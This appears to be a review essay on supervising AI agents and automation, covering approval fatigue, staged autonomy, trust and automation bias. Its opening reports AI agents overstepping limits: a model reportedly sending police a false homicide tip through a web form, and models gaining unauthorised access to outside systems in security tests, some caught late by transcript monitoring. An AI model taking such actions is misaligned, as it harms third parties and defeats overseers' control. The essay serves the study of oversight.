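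Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case that is awkward for anyone who wants to supervise agents mainly through goals and rules. Anthropic had reportedly told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote the instructions had to foresee what the model might do on a randomly chosen page, and did not anticipate this. A person who read the message before approving it would probably have stopped it. But someone who had already approved fifty harmless messages might not have read it, and a test that visits web pages automatically is unlikely to have a person reviewing each one.

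Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had been slow to find another error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first scan had left out the transcripts containing it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.

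No group of people could read that many records, so people who supervise after the fact have to rely on software to select what they see. A complete log helps little if nobody searches the right part of it. On the older scale, an agent at level 7 always informs the person after it acts, but if nobody reads the log, that person knows about as little as at level 8 or 9.

These incidents happened in tests, and a handful of cases can't show how often agents make mistakes that go unnoticed. But even a low rate could matter, because some actions can't be undone after someone finds a mistake in the log. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

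When Anthropic disclosed the October cases, it said it had already switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This limits what the agent can reach, so it works even when nobody is paying attention. Similarly, the factory could let the cooling agent adjust any valve except the ones that supply the furnace. The engineer would then have to approve only the few repairs where a mistake could do serious damage, and she would be more likely to read those requests.

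### Autonomy in stages

A designer can also require human approval for every action at first, then drop the requirement as evidence builds up. Utah began a pilot like this in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

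*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the system issues it. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Unlike Claude Code's early users, who each decided for themselves when to stop approving actions, the Utah physicians follow a schedule that applies whether or not they have come to like the system. Every early case adds to a record of how well the system performs.

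How much that record can prove depends on its length. If physicians examine 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6 and 1.2 percent. Approval fatigue could therefore make the system look safer than it is during the stage meant to justify giving it more autonomy. The pilot's organisers could measure how often physicians miss errors by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to their queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, while making sure that none reached a patient.

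The rarer an error is, the longer weekly sampling takes to find it. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, gets one in a hundred wrong, and a physician checks 20 of them. Each week's sample has about an 18 percent chance of containing an error, so the first one would take between five and six weeks to turn up on average. By then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be much harder to defend for a drug that can kill.

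## Does trust rise with autonomy?

Anthropic suggested that Claude Code's users switched off approvals because they had come to trust the agent. But the usage data would look much the same if giving the agent more autonomy had led users to trust it, or if its good performance had increased both trust and autonomy.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose two factories use the cooling agent. One engineer runs the veto version and rates her trust in the agent at 8 out of 10. The other runs the consent version and rates hers at 5. The veto version may have raised the first engineer's trust, because she sees finished repairs and no longer reads the details that might give her doubts. Or she may have chosen the veto version because she already trusted the agent. Her factory may also have simpler pipes, so that the agent gets 95 percent of faults right there and only 75 percent at the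 other, and each engineer based her trust and her choice of version on that accuracy.

If autonomy raises trust, and trust leads people to grant more autonomy, both could keep rising even if the agent gets no better. If the agent's good record causes both, the trust is based on performance and there is less to worry about.

Experiments can separate the three. To test whether autonomy raises trust, researchers would randomly assign engineers to a consent or a veto version of the same agent, with the same errors, and then ask how much they trust it. To test whether trust leads people to grant autonomy, they would vary trust while keeping the agent the same. For example, half the engineers could start with a week of easy faults and half with a week of hard ones, and then everyone would choose a version. To measure the effect of performance, they would vary the agent's accuracy within each version.

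### Trust in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of two degrees of automation, so their experiment tests whether autonomy raises trust. The 204 students, 102 with each aid, managed a simulated airspace for three half-hour sessions. During the sessions, 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Both aids dealt with 24 of these conflicts and missed the same six.

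The less autonomous aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths. Students then judged whether the aircraft would come too close and, if so, intervened. The more autonomous aid resolved the conflict itself by ordering one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet and recorded the change in a log. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 10, along with their workload, fatigue and engagement.

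Students who used the more autonomous aid reported almost one standard deviation more trust than those who used the other aid (d = .95). They also took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the aid had missed. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved (p = .14).

This suggests that autonomy raises trust, but the two aids also differed in how precise they looked. The sessions included 18 near-misses, pairs of aircraft that came close but would have passed each other safely, and the less autonomous aid highlighted near-misses as well as conflicts. If it highlighted all 18, only 24 of its 42 highlights (57 percent) marked a real conflict, whereas the autonomous aid moved aircraft that needed moving. Griffiths and colleagues had told students that a highlight didn't guarantee a conflict, but repeated highlights on harmless aircraft may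 still have made the aid seem worse. Its users also intervened unnecessarily more often (d = .63), and each unnecessary intervention set off a warning sound.

Some or all of the extra trust may therefore be a response to apparent accuracy. In a cleaner comparison, the less autonomous aid would highlight only the 24 pairs that the other aid moved and ask the student to approve each change. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the drones were about equally accurate under advice, consent and veto, and trust ratings did not differ significantly across the three.

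### Rising trust as a warning sign

The users of the autonomous aid were both more trusting and slower to take over, but the data don't support the conclusion that trust made them slow. Once Griffiths and colleagues controlled for which aid people used, students with higher trust were no slower than the rest. Something else about the autonomous aid probably explains most of the delay. For example, its users had less reason to be examining pairs of aircraft.

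Griffiths and colleagues also compared each student's trust ratings from shortly before a missed conflict with that student's own average. When trust was one point above average, the odds that the student would resolve the conflict were 1.36 times as high. A student who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts would then resolve about 84 percent.

The group's earlier study suggested the opposite. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024, first published online in 2022) tested 102 students with the same autonomous aid. A one-point rise in a student's own trust was associated with a takeover 9.79 seconds slower, but only among students whose average trust was at or above the average for the whole sample.

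One result concerns speed and the other concerns whether people resolve the conflict at all, but this doesn't fully explain why they differ. The 2025 study also measured speed, with the same aid and a similar group of students, and trust had no effect on it. The students in that study had first spent an hour detecting conflicts by hand, and they reported more fatigue and workload. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that the extra hour explains the difference, because performance was about the same in both studies.

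Griffiths and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of trust on performance differed between the two aids. A statistical model that allowed the effect to differ predicted performance no better than one that didn't. When they analysed the aids separately, a rise in trust improved detection with the less autonomous highlighting aid (odds 1.54 times as high) and had no significant effect with the autonomous one. These separate results don't establish a difference, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is the same size in both.

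Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust can rise because people get better at predicting what the automation will do. An engineer might trust the cooling agent more because she has learned that it errs mostly on sensor faults, and she will then watch the sensors closely. Another engineer, who trusts it more because nothing has gone wrong this month, will watch everything less, yet both would move from a 6 to an 8 on the questionnaire.

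Some researchers hope to build systems that hand work back to people when their state suggests that they would respond badly to a failure. If such a system treated rising trust as a danger sign, it would sometimes interrupt people who were doing unusually well. Workload looks more promising as a warning sign in the 2025 data, where a one-point rise above a student's own average cut the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. But the earlier study found no effect of workload, so it isn't ready to be used as a trigger either. Asking people where they expect the machine to fail may be more useful than asking how much they trust it.

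### Agents that act in a person's name

Students in the simulator had little to lose if the aid moved the wrong aircraft. But AI agents may use people's private information and send messages under their names, which gives people other reasons to distrust even a competent autonomous machine.

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built on a large language model (LLM) that wrote messages for its user in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or two simulated relatives. The 450 participants had supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

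With no autonomy, the participant had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. With risk-dependent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself, except that the participant had to approve any that a separate model flagged because they might reveal something sensitive. With full autonomy, the agent sent everything and the participant could only watch. Zhang and colleagues also varied what the agent could read: all the information, only what the participant was willing to share, or none of it. This made nine groups of about 50 people each.

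Participants trusted the risk-dependent agent more than the one that always asked, by an estimated 0.49 on the study's trust scale. Trust in the fully autonomous agent did not differ significantly from trust in the one that always asked. Access to private information affected trust more than autonomy did. Compared with an agent that could read all of people's private information, trust was 0.97 higher when the agent could read none of it and 0.88 higher when it could read only what people were willing to share. The advantage of risk-dependent autonomy was greatest when the agent could read everything.

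Participants felt more in control of the risk-dependent agent than of the one that asked them about every message. Zhang and colleagues think that constant requests can tire and burden people, whereas a request at a risky moment gives them control when they want it. Based on their statistical analysis, they attribute some of the extra trust to this sense of control. But participants rated control and trust in the same survey after the task, so trusting the agent may have made them feel more in control.

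The feeling of control may not have come with much extra vigilance. Among users of the risk-dependent agent, 68 percent correctly identified whether it had leaked private information, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message and 58 percent of those who could only watch. With roughly 150 people at each level, the six-point gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. The model that screened messages missed about 16 percent of those containing sensitive information, and participants who experienced such a miss trusted the agent less.

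You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, used three versions of a system that recognised medicines and recorded when people took them. All three had the same recognition software. One version recorded a dose only after the user confirmed it. Another recorded it automatically and let the user undo the entry. The fully automatic version also started the recognition by itself and offered no routine way to undo the result.

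Each participant tried all three versions with placebos or empty containers, and 27 people answered all the questions about trust. Average trust was 3.86 out of 5 with confirmation, 4.00 with undo and 3.72 with full automation. Only the gap between undo and full automation was significant. Ratings of control differed more, at 3.86, 4.01 and 3.14 respectively. Of the 32 people who ranked the versions, only three put full automation first, although they found it the least intrusive.

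The score didn't measure trust alone, because it included questions about knowing when to rely on the system. The fully automatic version also removed the undo button when it took over more of the work. People may have disliked only being unable to correct the system, and not that it acted for them. Testing a fully automatic version with an undo button would show whether this was the case.

You and Zhou interviewed 11 older adults, and several preferred full automation to keeping control. They included people with poor memory, weak sight or shaking hands. For them, a confirmation step that protects some users was another small task that could go wrong.

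### Regret after a competent action

People can also object to an action that the agent carries out well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks differed in privacy, stakes and whether the student could undo the result. Students rated each task from 1 to 5.

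| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
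| Check which assignment file to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a final check. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that a student accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. Eight students had a milder reaction when the agent planned the schedule, as they were surprised that it had saved a file in their folder.

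Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. High stakes alone did not have this effect, since students trusted the agent about as much to check their assignment as to do the low-stakes tasks. The table lists the assignment task as irreversible, but the agent only had to say which file to submit, so the student could still check the file before submitting anything.

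Students also rated the email as the least successful task, which might explain part of the drop in trust. It explains the demand for approval less well, because students rated the schedule second-lowest for success but were no keener for the agent to ask first on it than on the internship comparison. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't show whether irreversibility, visibility or the social awkwardness of writing to a professor mattered most.

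An engineer could react to the cooling agent in the same way. She may be happy for it to adjust pump speeds all night, because she can change them back, but she may object if it orders a replacement pump in her name, even if the factory needs one.

### From trust to delegation

In the studies described so far, researchers set the level of autonomy and participants responded to it. Outside the laboratory, people often choose the level themselves, and trust may well guide their choice. Lee and See wrote that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't.

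The link between trust and dependence is weaker than this suggests when researchers compare different people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had correlated the two and found that the average correlation was quite low, so a more trusting person does not necessarily depend on automation more. Research on AI is similarly divided, according to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), with some evidence that trust is a main driver of delegation and other evidence that what people report can differ from what they do.

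Some of this is to be expected, because people with the same level of trust may rate it differently. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also lists influences besides trust on how much people depend on automation that is always present, namely the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience. Following the same people through many decisions is more informative.

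In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people make 30 decisions each while checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. For each decision, participants could accept the AI's answer or act independently. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy was fixed within each task. Participants' beliefs about that accuracy were the main predictor of whether they delegated.

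Participants updated these beliefs in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. They also carried their beliefs over from one task to the next, although an AI's skill at grammar is little evidence of its skill at planning a trip. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Similarly, an engineer who has watched the cooling agent fix valves for a month may expect too much of it on sensors.

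The experiment is therefore some evidence that people delegate because of what they believe about the AI's accuracy, and not only because of what the AI has done. It does not show that trust causes delegation, because a belief about accuracy is only one part of trust and the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. People who like accepting help may also tend to think well of the helper.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry over their opinion of an agent's competence between tasks but decide separately, for each kind of action, whether it should ask. This could explain why the students' attitude changed sharply towards the email even though beliefs carry over between tasks.

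In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which expert players made a similar distinction between taking an AI agent's advice and letting it act alone. Up to three people and two agents formed a team, and on some questions any of them could answer as soon as they were confident enough. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could lose it points. Teams could therefore mute an agent, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game, but they still saw its suggestions on the questions they answered together.

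The 23 players worked with 16 agents and made 387 decisions about whether to mute them. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether players muted it. In one game, an agent was 90 percent confident that a clue described Willy Wonka. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

Gor and colleagues calculated the best moment to mute each agent and found that teams did so later in 73 percent of cases and earlier in 18 percent. The calculation uses perfect knowledge of how every agent would answer every question, so a team that sensibly waited for a few errors before muting would count as late. Late muting therefore doesn't mean that the players trusted the agents too much. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have if they had never muted an agent.

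In the tournament, experienced people granted and withdrew autonomy according to performance. The tournament is less informative about trust, because Gor and colleagues infer it from the players' decisions. It was also observational, so other features of an agent, such as how it explained its answers, may have influenced those decisions.

### What people say they want to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task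 in 15 percent of cases and none of it in 16 percent.

Wheeler and colleagues found that a one-point rise in trust was associated with a preference for about 0.47 points more automation, and with roughly triple the odds of choosing a higher level, after adjusting for the type of task and the respondent's background and attitudes. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling.

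Concern about privacy had no independent association with how much people wanted to automate. In the experiment with the messaging agent, however, access to private information reduced trust. Both results could hold if worries about privacy make people trust an agent less, and lower trust makes them delegate less. Adjusting for trust would then hide most of the effect of privacy concerns on delegation.

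The survey can't show whether trust leads to delegation. People answered both questions about the same imagined agent within a few minutes, and someone who badly wants to hand off a chore may rate the agent as more trustworthy. A good experience with AI could also have raised both answers, which would fit the finding about people who had used it for the task before.

People can want an agent to do most of the work and still want to supervise it. One respondent was happy for an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". On average, respondents trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

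### When trust rises and when it falls

The best supported of the three explanations is that good performance raises both trust and autonomy. Quiz teams muted agents that had been getting answers wrong, users of the messaging agent trusted it less after it missed a leak, and even the large difference in the air traffic experiment may come from how precise the aids looked. There is also reasonable evidence that people delegate more to a machine they trust, including when that trust is out of date or comes from a different task. The evidence that autonomy by itself raises trust is the weakest.

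The effect of autonomy on trust seems to depend on which decisions the machine takes over. Trust can rise when the machine stops asking about things people would rather not deal with, such as harmless messages. It tends to fall when people lose their last chance to stop or correct something that matters to them, such as a private detail being sent to a colleague. Moving the cooling agent from consent to veto might therefore increase the engineer's trust in it on pump speeds but reduce that trust on the furnace.

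Nobody has shown that trust and autonomy increase each other over time, but the experiments were too short to rule it out. The students controlled aircraft for an hour and a half, and the study of the messaging agent took about 15 minutes. Claude Code's records cover months of use, but they contain no measure of trust. To test this, researchers could ask a random sample of new users to rate their trust every week, and check whether it keeps rising after users switch off approvals, even when the agent's error rate stays the same.

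## Does automation bias rise with autonomy?

Automation bias could rise with autonomy even if trust does not. An engineer who trusts the cooling agent no more than before might check it less once it does more of the work, or might find it harder to disagree with a finished repair plan than with a diagnosis. Researchers usually test for automation bias by giving people an aid that is mostly right, making it wrong at least once, and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

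### When the aid recommends an action

The evidence that bias rises comes mainly from experiments comparing aids that describe a problem with aids that also recommend a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on simulated landing approaches in icy conditions. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and each requires a different response. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

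Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), including Sarter, give more detail. Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so pilots could feel which kind of icing they had. The aid was right 70 percent of the time.

Compared with no aid, both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate and hurt their performance when it was wrong. Pilots stalled 18 percent of the time with accurate information, 89 percent with inaccurate information and 30 percent with no aid. If those rates held across all the approaches, an aid that was right 70 percent of the time would lead to stalls on about 39 percent of them, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even.

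These stall rates combine the two displays, so they don't show how much worse the command display was. But Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was particularly harmful with command displays, and also when the icing was unfamiliar. They suggest using status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot may need an instruction immediately, even if it is sometimes wrong.

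It isn't entirely clear that autonomy caused the extra harm. Manzey and colleagues say the command display gave both the location of the ice and the response, but Bragg and colleagues say it gave the response instead of the location. If Bragg and colleagues are right, the pilots with the command display also had less information. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with the shaking she feels, but one who reads only an instruction first has to work out what kind of ice it implies.

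Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated command-and-control task. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, the study compared an aid that supported only information handling with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four aids helped when they were right, but when an aid was wrong, people decided less accurately than with no aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

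A plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose a response think about the state of the system and may notice that the diagnosis is wrong. In both experiments, people carried out the action themselves, so neither shows what happens when the machine also carries out the action.

### The space capsule experiment

Manzey and colleagues tested that further step in their first experiment with the simulated space capsule, in which users of the most automated aid later controlled the oxygen slightly less well by hand. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and each of the others had a different one of the three aids.

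Students could see the readings they needed to check a diagnosis only by clicking on them, and each reading then appeared for ten seconds. This let the software record which readings each student opened. Students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

Manzey and colleagues told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over the next two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

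| Aid | Students who got the last fault wrong | Average time to order the right repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | Longer than with an aid |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 28.3 seconds |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and action after approval | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 20.9 seconds |

Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between the three aids, though students with the most automated one made the fewest. The researchers had expected more errors with more automation.

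The groups are too small for the result to show that autonomy has no effect. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so a group's error rate changes by seven percentage points if one person decides differently. The data are compatible with an error rate for the most automated aid anywhere from about 40 points lower to more than 25 points higher than for the least automated one. An experiment would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 40 to 60 percent.

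The experiment gives much better evidence that having an aid matters. Of the 42 students with any aid, 18 got the last fault wrong, compared with one of the 14 without. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The fault was therefore not especially hard, and the aid's wrong diagnosis led people to miss it.

Autonomy did seem to affect how students checked the aid's diagnoses. Students with the most automated aid ordered repairs sooner than those who received only a diagnosis, although the diagnoses were identical. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students with the most automated aid accepted its suggestions more readily. Some of the difference may be because these students only had to approve a repair, while the others had to find it in a menu.

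The clicks are better evidence than the times. On average, students opened about 94 percent of what they needed to check a diagnosis, with no overall difference between the aids. They were less thorough when the check was harder, completing 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex, which they could confirm only by changing something in the system and watching the result. On the most complex faults, the group with the most automated aid did significantly less checking than the other two. Most of that group opened the readings but did not make the changes to the system. This was also the only group whose aid operated the controls during repairs, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that they got used to leaving the controls alone and did the same when checking.

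Skipping the extra checks did little harm because the readings alone were enough to expose the aid's one wrong diagnosis. If the aid had been wrong about a fault that students could confirm only by operating the controls, the group with the most automated aid might well have done worst, because it checked less.

An earlier experiment with a very similar task suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. Manzey and colleagues report that participants with the more autonomous aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when it broke down completely.

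The two experiments may not conflict. In the 2012 experiment, the machine waited for approval, so students who checked quickly or not at all got their repair sooner. Lorenz and colleagues' aid waited for a fixed period before acting, so people had that time to look at the readings and couldn't make it act sooner by agreeing. Manzey and colleagues note that this difference in time pressure, together with strong effects of practice, makes the earlier result hard to interpret. The difference suggests that people's checking depends partly on whether it delays the repair, which the level of autonomy doesn't determine by itself.

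People can also show severe automation bias when a machine has very little autonomy. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of an AI system. The system only suggested a category for each image. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was about 80 percent when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, it fell from 82 to 46 percent.

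Automation bias seems to rise sharply once a machine offers any answer, but there is little evidence that it keeps rising with each further step in autonomy. A wrong recommendation probably does more harm than a wrong diagnosis, but nobody has clearly shown that people follow more wrong advice when the machine will also carry it out. In the drone experiment, participants left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected under veto, but there were too few wrong labels to draw a firm conclusion.

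### Three routes to the same error

A person may accept a machine's wrong diagnosis because they didn't look at the evidence, or because they saw that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway. Earlier researchers had described both, and Manzey and colleagues add a third possibility, that a person looks at the contrary evidence without taking it in. For example, an engineer might open the pressure reading because the procedure requires it and glance at the number without noticing that it rules out a stuck valve.

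Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

While the aid was right, students who later caught its mistake and those who later missed it spent about equally long on each reading. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, presumably because they had seen something that didn't fit. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace, so they probably didn't weigh up the conflict, if they noticed it at all.

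In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contrary evidence but couldn't give a clear reason for ignoring it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

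This is good evidence that someone can look at a reading without taking it in, but it comes from very few people. Some of the four may also have noticed the low flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it in a way that suited their decision. Either way, a record of clicks can badly overstate how well people supervise a machine. If the factory's managers audited the engineer by counting how often she opened the pressure display, she could get a perfect score and still miss every wrong diagnosis.

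### After a first failure

The second experiment also tested what happens after people have seen the aid fail. All the students used the most automated aid, which gave them a wrong diagnosis at the end. For half of them, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start. Before the final error, students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

| | 5 correct diagnoses before the last fault | 20 correct diagnoses before the last fault |
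|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 percent of students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 percent of those who had, a significant difference. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Students who had never seen a failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, although one might expect people to become more careless as the aid keeps getting things right.

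Manzey and colleagues also note that a failure seems to affect what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the machine. Students who saw an early failure rated their trust in the aid much lower at first. Their ratings recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses but never reached those of the other students. Throughout, however, they checked carefully, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no failure.

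Designers could therefore include wrong diagnoses in training. The cooling agent's manufacturer might put a few in the engineer's first week, when someone else is there to catch them. But each student's session lasted at most about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep checking after six months of correct diagnoses. Experiencing a failure might also protect people mainly against similar mistakes. An engineer who once saw the agent misread a sensor may check sensors carefully but still miss a repair it made on the wrong branch.

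### Too much trust or too little effort

Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two accounts. In the first, people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save mental effort, without necessarily having any special respect for machines. In the second, people trust the machine more than its performance warrants, so they may follow it even after seeing evidence that it is wrong.

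Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone fails to consult readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which someone pays attention to the evidence but follows the machine anyway. Looking without seeing fits neither type neatly, since the person consults the evidence without paying attention to it. It seems closer to the weak type, because a lack of attention causes both.

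Several findings support the effort account. The students in the space capsule left out more steps when checks were harder. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which both Jovchevski and colleagues and Romeo and Conti discuss, found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so competition from other tasks can't be the whole explanation. The review linked the bias to how hard it is to verify the machine's output. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found only a weak relationship between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions than people. The relationship had been strong in their earlier work, where participants could easily get all the information. They concluded that effort matters more, and belief less, when information is harder to obtain.

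Other findings are hard to explain without trust. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which they studied another player's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 percent did when advice labelled as an AI system's recommended it. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as a human expert's. These people had already formed a judgement, so they didn't save effort by abandoning it.

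Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the system's. This improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases as strong automation bias.

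That conclusion depends on the definition of bias. If an expert is unsure and the system usually does better, it is reasonable to defer to it, even though this will sometimes replace a good estimate with a bad one. Jovchevski and colleagues argue, however, that trust is miscalibrated if it exceeds what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the person is. They are right that a lack of confidence doesn't excuse every case of deference. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system has seen few applicants with irregular incomes, but follows it on such an applicant anyway. But judging whether the pathologists trusted the system too much would require examining their whole policy of when to defer, and the difference between 38 bad outcomes and 29 good ones could easily be chance.

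If excessive trust causes automation bias, more autonomy should increase the bias only where it increases trust, and there is little evidence that autonomy does so by itself. If the bias instead comes from people saving effort, it should depend on how much more work it takes to check the machine than to agree with it.

Suppose the engineer needs ten minutes to check a repair. If the agent needs her consent before acting, her check delays the repair by ten minutes. If the agent counts down for ten minutes before acting, her check adds no delay. If it has already made the repair, the check still takes ten minutes, and she has to undo the work if she finds a mistake. On the effort account, she would check most often during the countdown, which is in the middle of the autonomy scale, and less often at the levels on either side. This is roughly what one would expect from the experiments by Lorenz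 and colleagues and by Manzey and colleagues, although neither was designed to test it.

Inattention and excessive trust probably both cause errors, but in different circumstances. In the space capsule, the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Anyone who understood them had little reason to side with the aid, and only one of the 11 students in the second experiment knowingly did. The share of tumour cells in a sample and another player's intentions are much less certain, so people have more room to doubt themselves. The engineer is more likely to err through inattention when a gauge could settle the question, and through excessive trust when the gauges are ambiguous.

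### Supervising cars and AI agents

Driving studies provide much more data on where people look, although they compare driving by hand with only one kind of automation. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The cars or simulators could steer and control their speed, but drivers had to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. Drivers looked away from the road about half a standard deviation more with the automation on.

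Drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without the automation, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that people relax because the machine has taken over. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising a car can leave drivers bored, so they look around to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. If so, people who check less are mostly redirecting their effort rather than saving it.

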